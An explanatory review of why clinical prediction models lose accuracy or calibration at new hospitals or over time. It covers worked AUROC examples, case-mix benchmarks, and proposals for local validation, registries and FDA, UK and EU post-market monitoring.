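The alerts may have affected the measured accuracy as well. After the model went live at the second hospital, the monthly share of patients in whom staff detected delirium rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. Staff often overlook delirium unless they test for it. If they test flagged patients more thoroughly than others, they will find more of the delirium in flagged patients and miss more of it in the rest, and both make the model look more accurate. In a fair check, staff would assess a random sample of patients regardless of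 the model's score.

Other delirium models have performed less well on new data. *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* describes a model for older patients in intensive care. Its AUROC fell from about 0.85 on internal data to between 0.74 and 0.78 in an external database. *Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data* reviews 29 studies and concludes that more complex models did not consistently transfer better than simple ones. Only a minority of the models had been tested prospectively.

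### Surgical hypothermia models outside their home hospitals

Patients often get cold during an operation, and a core temperature below 36 °C (hypothermia) raises the risk of bleeding and wound infection. A review in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* pooled 28 studies of models that predict hypothermia, with 60,796 patients. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the average C-index was 0.84 in both the training data and internal validation, but 0.76 in external validation. Specificity in external data was between 0.58 and 0.75, so the models would have wrongly flagged 25% to 42% of the patients who stayed warm.

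The drop of 0.08 is an average over different groups of studies, and only some models were tested externally, so it may not match the loss of any single model. The confidence intervals for internal validation (0.81 to 0.88) and external validation (0.71 to 0.82) also overlap slightly.

Yesil blames overfitting to local data. But if the models had mainly learned chance patterns in their training patients, the C-index should have been lower in a sound internal validation than in training, and it was just as high. Differences between hospitals seem at least as likely a cause. For example, the usual inputs include operating room temperature, and its effect on a patient probably depends on how the hospital warms people during surgery. Many models also used information from the operation itself, such as its total duration, which isn't known at the start, when staff would have to decide whom to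 warm. Even the external results may therefore be better than a hospital could achieve in practice.

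## What results from several hospitals can and cannot prove

Suppose the ward model has done well at ten hospitals and an eleventh is deciding whether to buy it. The obvious argument is that the model worked at several hospitals, so its predictions will be stable at the next one. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The tested hospitals resemble the next one.
2. The test data contained the noise that the model will meet in use.
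3. Conditions will not change after the test.
4. All the hospitals, including the next one, measure the outcome in the same way.
5. If predictions for individual patients were unstable, the average accuracy at each hospital would have shown it.

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) disputes most of these premises, though each premise can be reasonably defended.

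### Whether the next hospital resembles the others

Hospitals can have different patients even when they use the same admission criteria. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe a test of ovarian cancer models at 17 centres in seven countries. The average patient age at the nine largest centres ranged from 43 to 56. In specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Every model had a lower AUROC outside the specialist centres. Good results from ten specialist centres would therefore be weak evidence that a model would work well in a general hospital.

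Even results from many hospitals leave considerable uncertainty about how well a model will perform at a new one. *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models* (van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,603 external validations of 469 cardiology models. A model's true AUROC varied between validations with a standard deviation of about 0.055. Even with a standard deviation of 0.05, the AUROC in a new setting could be 0.1 above or below the average, however many validations came before. Half of the models had two validations or fewer, and the usual methods grossly underestimate this uncertainty when there are fewer than five.

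A hospital can still get a forecast with realistic uncertainty from a few validations. Van Leeuwen and colleagues assume that a new model's performance varies about as much as that of the other 469 models, and their intervals then contained the true value about as often as they should. Researchers may also be able to estimate performance at a hospital unlike the average one if they know how it differs. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) proposes combining studies to estimate a model's performance in one stated target population. If a model does worse in patients over 80, for example, the estimate should allow for how many of them the next hospital treats.

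Differences between hospitals can help predict how a model will perform elsewhere only if they have been recorded. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) cite a model that detected hip fractures on X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When researchers compared patients with and without fractures who were alike in age, sex, weight, pain and recent falls, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also matched the scanner, the urgency of the request and other hospital routines, it fell to 0.52, hardly better than chance. Patient characteristics alone would therefore not be enough to predict how such a model would perform at another hospital.

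### Noise that the test data lacked

People who supply a model's inputs can introduce as much noise as sensors do. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues (2023) describe, eight radiologists rated the same 100 liver scans for the risk that a tumour had invaded small blood vessels. The radiologists' AUROCs ranged from 0.60 to 0.74. A model that uses such ratings could do well in a test with expert readers and badly in a hospital without them. In another study, 40 clinicians recorded whether women with ovarian tumours used hormonal therapy. The share they recorded as users ranged from almost none to about 20%, partly because they disagreed about what counted as hormonal therapy.

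Silent evaluation best supports the second premise, because live data from ten hospitals probably include the common faults. It can't reveal faults caused by a device that none of the hospitals owns. Adding the same artificial corruption to the data at every hospital would test for some of those faults, but only the ones someone has thought of.

### Changes after the test

EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, shows how a widely used model can go out of date. Van Calster and colleagues (2023) report that, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Surgeons were operating on older patients, perhaps because anaesthesia and aftercare had improved. Testing the model at every heart unit in both countries in 2001 would not have revealed the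 later error.

However, EuroSCORE's AUROC showed no systematic decline, staying between 0.79 and 0.85. Models for kidney injury at US veterans' hospitals also kept a steady AUROC of roughly 0.75 from 2003 to 2012, though they increasingly overestimated risk. A defender of the third premise can therefore argue that conditions may change as long as the hospital monitors and corrects calibration. This is a good defence of using the model, but it gives up part of the original argument, because the hospital would then be relying on its own monitoring rather than on the ten earlier results.

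### Whether hospitals measure the same outcome

Van Calster and colleagues (2023) use two examples to show that a model's accuracy depends on who decides the correct answer, as it did for sepsis. Seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia, and all agreed on only 52. A review of 27 studies of delirium models found about ten methods of detecting delirium, and its reported frequency varied widely.

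Results can also mislead when every hospital labels patients the same way. If ten hospitals all identify sepsis from billing codes, similar AUROCs show only that the model predicts those codes about equally well at each one. The codes may miss the same kinds of patients at every hospital, and comparing the AUROCs would not reveal this.

The fourth premise is much safer when the outcome is death, which hospitals rarely record wrongly. For other outcomes, one panel of experts could relabel a sample of patients from each hospital. This would show whether the hospitals' labels differ, though the panel may have its own labelling habits.

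### Average accuracy and the individual patient

An ordinary evaluation applies one frozen model to one set of inputs per patient at any given time. It cannot measure how much a prediction would have changed if a nurse had taken the reading a minute later, or if the developers had developed the model from a different sample. Riley and Collins's bootstrap results show how much predictions can change with the development sample even when the AUROC hardly varies.

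Unstable predictions should reduce accuracy, so a high AUROC limits how unstable they can be, but only loosely. In the earlier blood-test example, noise could easily change a predicted risk from 10% to 15% while the AUROC fell by only 0.02. Ordinary differences between hospitals would hide a fall that small.

Researchers can also average a model's performance over similar people instead of over everyone. *Local Discrimination of Binary Classifiers via Localized AUC Functional* (2026) maps the kinds of people among whom a model ranks cardiovascular risk well or badly. The researchers built the map with data from NHANES, a US health survey, and applied it to 355,122 participants in the UK Biobank. A doctor could use such a map to see that a patient belongs to a group in which the model ranks risk poorly. Because the map describes groups, measuring how stable one patient's prediction is still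 requires repeat readings or refitted models.

### A drop in AUROC without a fault

The opposite inference, that a model must be faulty if its accuracy falls at a new hospital, is also unsafe. Imagine a model whose predicted risks are exactly right at two hospitals. At Hospital A, half of the patients have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 45%. At Hospital B, half have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 30%. With 200 patients at each hospital, the expected numbers are:

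| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Events among the 100 lower-risk patients | 5 | 20 |
| Events among the 100 higher-risk patients | 45 | 30 |
| Pairs of one patient with the event and one without | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Pairs in the right order | 4,275 | 2,400 |
| Pairs with equal predicted risks | 2,950 | 3,700 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.57 |

A tie counts as half a correct pair, so the AUROC is (4,275 + 1,475) / 7,500 at A and (2,400 + 1,850) / 7,500 at B. At both hospitals, the average risk is 25% and the model has a calibration intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The AUROC is 0.20 lower at B only because the patients there are more alike.

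Retraining would not help Hospital B, because no model with the same inputs can rank its patients better. Hospital B might still be right not to buy the model, because if doctors treat only patients whose risk is above 40%, the model selects half of the patients at A and nobody at B. To be more useful at B, the model would need new inputs that distinguish between patients it now treats as identical.

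A model can also keep its AUROC in a new population where its predicted risks are wrong. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated a model with one input, weighted 3. In the new population, the input varied 1.5 times as much, but its correct weight was only 2. The wider variation made patients easier to rank and the weaker effect made them harder to rank. These changes offset each other, and the AUROC was 0.92 in both populations. The calibration slope in the new population would be 2/3, so a predicted risk of 90% would mean an actual risk of about 81%.

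*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) argues that whether a change in case mix should affect a model's AUROC or its calibration depends on what the model predicts. A prognostic model usually predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol, so a new mix of patients can change its AUROC while it stays calibrated, as in the thought experiment. A diagnostic model usually infers a disease from its effects, so a change in prevalence can change its calibration while its AUROC stays the same, as in the earlier pneumonia example.

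The evidence for this is suggestive. In 1,170 validations of 342 cardiovascular models, the variance of the relative change in AUROC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and many real models mix causes and effects.

Van Amsterdam concludes that if a model's AUROC and calibration are both the same at every test hospital, the hospitals were too alike to test it properly. A stable AUROC with changing calibration, or the reverse, would be better evidence of robustness. This is a useful warning but not a strict rule, because two changes in case mix can occasionally cancel out and leave the AUROC unchanged.

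### Benchmarks for case mix

Researchers can calculate what the AUROC at a new hospital would be if the model were correct:

1. Run the model on the new patients and record each predicted risk.
2. Draw an imaginary outcome for each patient with that probability, so that a patient with a risk of 30% has the event in about 30% of the draws.
3. Calculate the AUROC of the predictions against the imaginary outcomes.
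4. Repeat the draws at least 100 times and take the average.

At Hospital B, this benchmark would be 0.57, the same as the observed AUROC, so the model is not at fault. A second benchmark, the AUROC after refitting the model's weights to the new patients, measures how well the same inputs could rank those patients.

Nieboer and colleagues applied both benchmarks to a model that predicts death within six months of a brain injury from age, movement and the reaction of the pupils. Its AUROC was 0.71 in the trial that supplied the training data and ranged from 0.64 to 0.85 in 14 other studies. Four of them show how the benchmarks work:

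| Study | Observed AUROC | AUROC if the predicted risks were correct | AUROC after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLIN | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| HIT I | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| HIT II | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| APOE | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

In SLIN, the AUROC fell mainly because the patients were more alike. In HIT I, the benchmarks show that the model's weights suited the patients badly, which the slight rise in AUROC would have hidden. In APOE, the model ranked patients far better than its own predicted risks implied, so its predictions were probably not extreme enough.

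Nieboer and colleagues also examined a proposed shortcut, a test that gives a single p-value for whether a model transfers. The test flagged a problem in at most 3% of samples in the simulation where the model's weights were wrong, but in up to 39% when the model was correct and only the case mix had changed.

Differences in case mix can explain a substantial part of a drop in performance. Across 104 cardiovascular models that Van Calster and colleagues (2023) discuss, the median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in external validation. Adjusting for differences between patients raised the external median to 0.68, accounting for a third of the drop. The external data came from clinical trials, whose patients tend to be more alike than usual, so the share may be smaller in ordinary hospitals.

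The first benchmark is calculated as if the spread of predicted risks reflected only real differences between patients. If a noisy analyser spreads out the readings, the benchmark rises although the patients are no more varied, and the observed AUROC falls. The gap then looks like a fault in the model's weights. The second benchmark needs many patients with the outcome, because a model refitted to only a few will look better than it is.

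### Matching new patients to the original ones

Another approach is to test the model on new patients who resemble the original ones. Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues, in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, recommend first measuring how much the two groups differ. One way is to train a second model to predict which group a patient comes from. De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues, in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*, weight patients differently to separate the effect of case mix from that of the model's coefficients.

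*Rethinking external validation for the target population*, from May 2026, replaces the second model with an autoencoder. This is a neural network that compresses a patient's data into a few numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. It trains only on patients from the development hospitals, so it reconstructs similar patients well and unusual ones badly. Each new patient then gets a weight:

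weight = similarity to the development patients / similarity to the new hospital's patients

Patients count for more if they are typical of the development hospitals but rare at the new one. The researchers tested this on 10,693 patients at five Dutch hospitals who had received a new aortic valve through a catheter. They built a logistic regression to predict death within 30 days using data from four hospitals, tested it at the fifth, and repeated this until each hospital had been the test site. They evaluated the predictions with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), where lower is better.

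| Hospital left out | Deaths within 30 days | Worse than the internal test? | After matching | Share of unusual patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8% | Yes | Gap smaller or gone | Substantial |
| 2 | 3.2% | No clear gap | No gap to explain | Small |
| 3 | 3.8% | Yes | Gap smaller or gone | Small |
| 4 | 3.9% | Yes | Gap smaller or gone | Substantial |
| 5 | 2.7% | Yes | Gap remains | Substantial |

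At Hospital 4, the error rose gradually as patients differed more from the development group, then sharply among the most unusual tenth. The researchers conclude that the model remains suitable for the four hospitals that supplied its data, if software withholds predictions for very unusual patients. But Hospital 4 still has to treat those patients and needs a model that works for them.

The researchers explain Hospital 5's result by suggesting that patients with the same inputs may have a lower risk there. Its death rate was 2.7%, or 2.8% after matching, compared with 3.4% at the other four. But the difference could be chance, because the 2.7% represents only about 45 deaths and has a 95% interval of roughly 2.0% to 3.6%. A lower death rate should also improve the Brier score. Predicting the average risk for everyone would score 0.033 where 3.4% die and 0.026 where 2.7% die. Something else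 must have made Hospital 5's score worse, possibly a difference in practice. Doctors there reached the heart through the leg artery in 56% of patients, compared with 80% to 95% at the other hospitals.

Matching works only if the new hospital has enough patients of every kind in the development group, because weighting can't make up for missing patients. It also depends on how well the autoencoder measures similarity. Even perfect matching equalises only the recorded inputs, so any remaining gap in performance could come from overfitting, different treatment or different labels.

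### Splitting a drop into parts

Some methods estimate how much of a drop comes from a change in P(X), the mix of patients, and how much from a change in P(Y | X), the risk of patients with the same inputs. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare both settings on a shared mix of patients. Suppose a model makes more errors at a new hospital than at the old one:

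| | Old hospital | New hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with several illnesses | 20% | 60% |
| Error rate, patients with one illness | 5% | 10% |
| Error rate, patients with several illnesses | 30% | 35% |
| Error rate, all patients | 10% | 25% |

The shared mix gives most weight to patients who are common in both places:

share in the mix ∝ (old share × new share) / (old share + new share)

Here 64% of the shared mix has one illness and 36% has several. Moving from the old hospital to the new one then takes three steps:

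1. Change the old hospital's patients to the shared mix but keep its error rates. Errors rise from 10% to 14%, because of X.
2. Keep the shared mix but switch to the new hospital's error rates. Errors rise from 14% to 19%, because of Y given X.
3. Change the shared mix to the new hospital's patients. Errors rise from 19% to 25%, because of X again.

Of the 15 percentage points, 10 come from the mix of patients and 5 from a changed relationship between inputs and outcome. When there are many inputs, the weights come from a classifier trained to distinguish the hospitals. The method works for any measure that is an average over patients, such as the error rate or the Brier score, but not for the AUROC, which is an average over pairs of patients.

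The calculation requires patients who could have come from either hospital. It is impossible in the thought experiment because no patient at Hospital A has the same inputs as any patient at Hospital B.

A missing input can also lead to the wrong explanation for a drop in accuracy. Cai and colleagues give an example from outside medicine, in which a model trained in West Virginia predicts who has a job. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, and the method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relationship between the inputs and the outcome (Y given X). The researchers had deliberately left out education, which differs between the states. After they added it and retrained the model on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland was 70%, which showed that the apparent change in the relationship came from the difference in education.

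An average can also hide a large drop in accuracy in one group. In *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025) therefore search for groups in which accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen tolerance, then test which inputs could explain the fall. They applied this method to a model that predicts unplanned readmission, trained at an academic hospital and moved to a safety-net hospital. Accuracy fell by 6.1% overall but by 15.4% in a group that made up 42% of the new patients.

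The main suspected cause was the number of earlier emergency visits, which the method flagged for both X and Y given X. Singh and colleagues thought this might mean that the definition of the input had changed. They checked the software and found that the two hospitals extracted the number differently. After they corrected this, the change in X no longer caused a significant drop in any group. Without that check, someone might have retrained the model when the only problem was how one input was counted.

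The method can miss harmful changes. In simulations with 8,000 cases from each setting, it detected a harmful change in X 94% of the time, but one in Y given X only 56% of the time. Even when it correctly detects a change in Y given X, it does not show whether the cause is different treatment, stricter labels, a noisier analyser or an unrecorded difference between patients. Finding the cause takes evidence from outside the data, as it did with the chest X-rays.

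### Whether a model can ever be "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues (2023) conclude that no prediction model is ever truly validated, because patients and measurements vary between places and change over time. A single external validation shows only how a model performed in one place and period. For example, researchers tested a model for death from COVID-19 in 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. The prediction interval for the AUROC in a new group ran from 0.63 to 0.87. The interval for the ratio of observed to predicted deaths ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occurred in one hospital and about half as many in another.

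They want researchers to keep testing, but to develop fewer new models and test promising ones more thoroughly, including a local test before a hospital starts using a model. They reject pass marks such as an AUROC above 0.7, which have no scientific basis. They also question some journals' rule that every new model needs an external validation, because developers may report only the setting where the model did well. Good results from tens of varied locations would be reassuring but would not guarantee that the model works at the next one.

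Defenders of external validation mostly accept this reasoning and worry more about how little testing is done. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) calls external validation important but often neglected. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* agrees that the word "validated" is a problem, because readers may mistake it for approval for clinical use. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced* (2023) goes further and proposes recurring local validation instead.

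The claim that no model is ever validated is correct if "validated" means guaranteed to work at the next hospital, but few medical findings would meet that standard. Results from several hospitals can support or refute a more modest claim, one that can withstand all the objections above. For example, a team could report that the ward model's AUROC will probably lie between 0.72 and 0.88 at similar hospitals that measure the same inputs and outcome in the same way, as long as practice stays about the same.

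Results from several hospitals cannot show that a model benefits patients. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, discuss PHREND, certified software that predicts which drug will work best for a person with multiple sclerosis. A model built in the same way gave similar predictions in a large French data set, but this does not show that patients do better when doctors follow the software's advice. Mansmann and Ön calculate that a trial to detect a rise in successful treatment from 65% to 70% would need 1,380 patients in each group and could take four years.

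## Proposals for repeated testing across hospitals

A model that does well in one evaluation can fail at another hospital or a year later, so several groups want testing to continue for as long as a model is in use. Most models start with little evidence from live care. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to a registered prospective trial. Studies of three devices measured outcomes such as death or readmission. The proposals differ mainly in who does the testing and whose patients it includes.

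### Recurring local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues made the case for local testing in a 2023 letter, *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*. They want every hospital to do the following:

1. Run the model on the hospital's past records, if it has suitable ones.
2. Run it silently on live data and compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.
3. Fine-tune the model on the data from the silent period.
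4. Start using the model, and repeat the test at regular intervals.

Software companies already monitor and retrain their models routinely. Youssef and colleagues argue that medicine should do the same because many models use inputs that reflect how a hospital works, such as when staff order a test. They would question how a readmission model could do equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. They add that staff in different hospitals act differently on the same prediction, so testing a model elsewhere cannot show whether it is useful locally. Robert Califf, then FDA commissioner, took a similar view, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024).

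A local test uses the hospital's own analysers, record software and testing habits, so it covers several causes of instability at once. Its main weakness is that one hospital may have too few patients. Suppose a small hospital has 2,000 ward patients a year, of whom 100 deteriorate. It would need a full year to reach the suggested minimum of 100 events. If the model predicted 110 deteriorations in that year, the ratio of observed to predicted events would be 0.91, with a 95% interval from about 0.74 to 1.08, so the hospital could not tell whether the model overestimates risk. A year may also be too long to wait, because two of the four systems that Kopanitsa followed had clearly lost calibration within six months.

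Youssef and colleagues point out that even a little local data can help adapt a model. Checking whether the adapted model works takes more data, which must come from different patients. Tuning also leaves each hospital with a slightly different model, which makes results harder to compare, as happened when the four health systems tuned Epic's second sepsis model.

Local testing is a weaker replacement for external validation than the letter's title suggests. *From bedside to bench* calls external validation essential for any tool that doctors will use outside the setting where it was developed, though it agrees that researchers must repeat the validation. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends matching the test to the intended use. A hospital that builds a model for itself mainly needs local and silent tests,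 while a model meant for many hospitals also needs tests across institutions. Both kinds of testing are worth keeping because a hospital choosing between five sepsis models can hardly run all five silently for a year, but published external results can help it narrow the choice.

Many hospitals already do some local testing. Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals*, analysed a 2023 survey in which 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high operating margins were more likely to test locally. These figures are three years old, and a single local test falls well short of the recurring tests Youssef and colleagues want.

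### What became of the assurance laboratories

Hospitals that cannot test models themselves could have outside laboratories do it. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposed a public-private network of laboratories that would test models to common standards and share reports on their performance. Nigam Shah had also signed the letter on local validation two months earlier, so outside testing and local validation may be compatible.

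The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, took up the plan. CHAI intended the laboratories to evaluate models before deployment, during implementation and afterwards. Its chief executive, Brian Anderson, spoke of roughly 30 laboratories across the country.

Supporters recognised the difficulties early. Mayo Clinic Platform's *Is Your AI Algorithm Ready for Prime Time?* warned that algorithms approved by a national network would disappoint if the network ignored local workflows. But requiring every hospital to set up its own laboratory would put small hospitals at a disadvantage, and laboratories run by large AI developers would raise ethical problems. Shah and colleagues themselves suggested starting with a few laboratories that tried different approaches, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Increased Use of Artificial Intelligence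 in Healthcare*.

The national network never opened. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes a meeting in October 2024 at which about 80 people from member organisations were still asking who the customers would be and who would pay. At the time, Anderson was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year. He now calls the concept a misstep and says it collapsed in early 2025. One of the best-resourced hospitals in the country had told him it was spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. He concluded that hospitals wanted help monitoring models they already used more than they wanted help testing models before buying them. CHAI then turned to partnerships with companies that sell monitoring software.

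Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* describes a partnership that did resemble a laboratory. Developers of heart failure models could have them tested on records from Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse School of Medicine in Atlanta. The company BeeKeeperAI would run the model on a secure platform that hid the records from the developer and the model from the hospitals. A simple test might take a week or two. However, the developer would pay for the test and decide whether to publish the result, so results could be reported selectively. The service also could not test a model on the data of a hospital that was considering buying it, and no developer had a model ready to test when the service opened.

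In October 2025, the deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, accused CHAI of trying to regulate the industry in a Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They also refused to make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories. CHAI denies wanting to be a gatekeeper. Microsoft and Amazon left the coalition after the article, but by Anderson's account the laboratories had failed months earlier.

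Narrower projects have continued. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for cardiovascular models, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has run pilots of a laboratory for researchers. Some states are setting up sandboxes, supervised schemes for trying out healthcare AI. In *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap* (Hughes, 2026), Anderson describes the lack of proof that the tools work as a bigger obstacle than policy.

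### Registries of live performance

In a registry, hospitals keep using a model and send its results to a central body, which compares them. The American College of Radiology's registry for imaging software, Assess-AI, compares the software's findings with radiologists' reports and shows each site how its results differ from those of other sites. *Washington Download* (2025), from the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA), reports that AMIA asked the FDA to support similar data sharing between institutions.

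Pooling results in a registry makes up for the small number of patients at each hospital. Suppose 20 hospitals like the one above use the same ward model, and a software update makes it predict 110 deteriorations at each hospital when 100 occur. No single hospital can distinguish this from chance. Across all 20, the ratio of observed to predicted events is the same, 0.91, but its interval is about 0.87 to 0.95, so the model clearly overestimates risk.

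Suppose the update causes no error, but the lactate feed breaks at one hospital, and the model predicts 50 deteriorations there instead of 100. Staff at that hospital could see that twice as many patients deteriorated as predicted. In the pooled data, the ratio of observed to predicted deteriorations is 2,000/1,950, or 1.03, which chance could easily explain. A registry therefore has to calculate results for each hospital as well as pooled results.

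Comparing the software's findings with radiologists' reports takes little extra work because the reports already exist. But if radiologists see the software's finding before they write the report, they may repeat its mistakes, and the registry would count those mistakes as correct. A hospital could have a second radiologist read a random sample of scans without seeing the software's output.

### The FDA's request for comment and its work with ECRI

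The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) notes that developers mostly evaluate AI devices with past data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The FDA asked hospitals, companies and the public which measures they use to monitor these devices, what triggers a closer check and how they respond when performance declines. The document proposed no new policy. It drew more than 100 comments, according to MedTech Dive.

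Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year include finalising guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life cycle. Guidance on pulse oximeters, whose readings many models use, is a second-tier priority.

The most concrete step is a contract with ECRI, a US patient-safety nonprofit. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced at a conference on 18 November 2026 that ECRI would help the FDA develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he was looking for hospitals to take part but gave no timetable or contract value. ECRI (2026) published its own announcement on 3 December.

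Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse more than 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards. Unless hospitals supply data they already have, a full year of results is unlikely before 2028. Yesil calls the project a nationwide surveillance system, whereas Schabacker more modestly describes a framework that hospitals would help to build.

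In August 2026, ECRI announced that its network for reporting problems with medical devices would also collect and investigate errors involving AI, and by November the network had received its first such reports. These reports can reveal an obvious failure quickly, but a nurse looking at one patient cannot see that a predicted risk of 10% should have been 7%.

Recalls suggest that early monitoring matters most. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes a study of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had 182 recalls between them. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors. Part of that early peak may be because many of the devices were too new to have had a late recall. Faults that appear so soon are more likely to be original defects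 than drift, so a local test before use might have caught some of them.

### Which causes each proposal could detect

| Proposal | Who tests, and on what data | How often | Could detect | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurring local validation | The hospital, on its own past and live records | Before use, then at intervals | Late or missing data, different equipment, local case mix, drift | Small changes at small hospitals; errors in its own outcome labels |
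| Assurance laboratory | An outside body, on prepared records from a few hospitals | When a developer asks | Overfitting; site shift among those hospitals | Faults in live data; later drift |
| Performance registry | A central body, on results from many hospitals | Continuously | Site shift; drift, including small changes that affect many hospitals | Errors that all the hospitals' labels share |
| Incident reporting | Staff who notice a failure, on single cases | When something goes wrong | Conspicuous artefacts and breakdowns | Gradual loss of calibration |
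| FDA and ECRI project | ECRI, on data from participating hospitals | Over more than 12 months | Drift; site shift among those hospitals | Problems at hospitals unlike the participants |

The biggest gap in these proposals is testing for noise. All of the tests would include whatever noise is in the records, but none of the proposals specifically includes repeat measurements or artificial corruption. A laboratory could easily corrupt the test data because it controls them, but only hospitals can measure the same patient twice. Refit instability would also go unnoticed unless regulators asked developers for bootstrap results before authorising a model. Every approach that uses patient outcomes after deployment also has to account for how treatment affects those outcomes.

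### Duties in the UK and the European Union

Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US all moved more of their oversight from the approval process into real-world use during 2026. He expects monitoring duties to help patients only if somebody enforces and funds them. Yesil reports that draft UK guidance would limit five prostate imaging tools to a two-year trial period instead of full adoption.

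UK developers have to provide evidence that a device works as intended throughout its life. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the views of an expert group convened by the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency. The group wants the response to drift to depend on its speed, size, cause and effect on patients. The paper also discusses predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes future updates so that it can make them without seeking a new authorisation each time. Such a plan could allow a manufacturer to recalibrate a model quickly once someone has noticed that it needs recalibrating.

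In the EU, medical device manufacturers must already monitor their products after sale. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, adds duties for high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale. Manufacturers must collect and analyse performance data throughout the system's life. Hospitals must also monitor the system's operation. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the manufacturer.

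These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, the device rules remain the main source of monitoring duties, which fall mostly on manufacturers.

### Who pays, and who switches a model off

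RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* reports that the trade group AdvaMed and the company Olympus told the FDA that existing rules are sufficient. They argued that quality-management rules already require companies to investigate complaints and monitor their products, so separate rules for AI would duplicate this work. Another trade group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, suggested that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may not need monitoring after sale.

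The evidence is against the last suggestion. Kopanitsa's four models were locked for up to two years, and calibration worsened in all of them. Rotalinti and colleagues describe an AI system for breast screening that recalled three times as many women after a software update to the mammography equipment, although the AI had not changed. Complaints are also a poor way to find such problems, because each prediction can look plausible on its own.

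The American Hospital Association wants manufacturers to take responsibility for monitoring AI devices. Its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) argues that hospitals often cannot see how a model works and that many rural and safety-net hospitals lack the staff to monitor one. The association wants standards for what vendors should measure, when they should investigate and when they should inform users. It also wants the FDA's incident forms, which now distinguish only malfunctions, injuries and deaths, to record differences between a model's training data and its current patients.

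Vendors cannot do all the monitoring themselves, because hospitals hold the outcomes and control the data feeds. In Kopanitsa's study, the warning signs were missing vital signs and unfinished forms, which a vendor might never see. The vendor could reasonably pay for the monitoring software and set the limits, while the hospital supplies outcomes and repairs its feeds. Somebody else should be able to check the results, because the vendor has an interest in good ones. Patient advocates who wrote to the FDA asked for public reporting and for measures of harms that accuracy figures leave out, such as extra appointments and distress.

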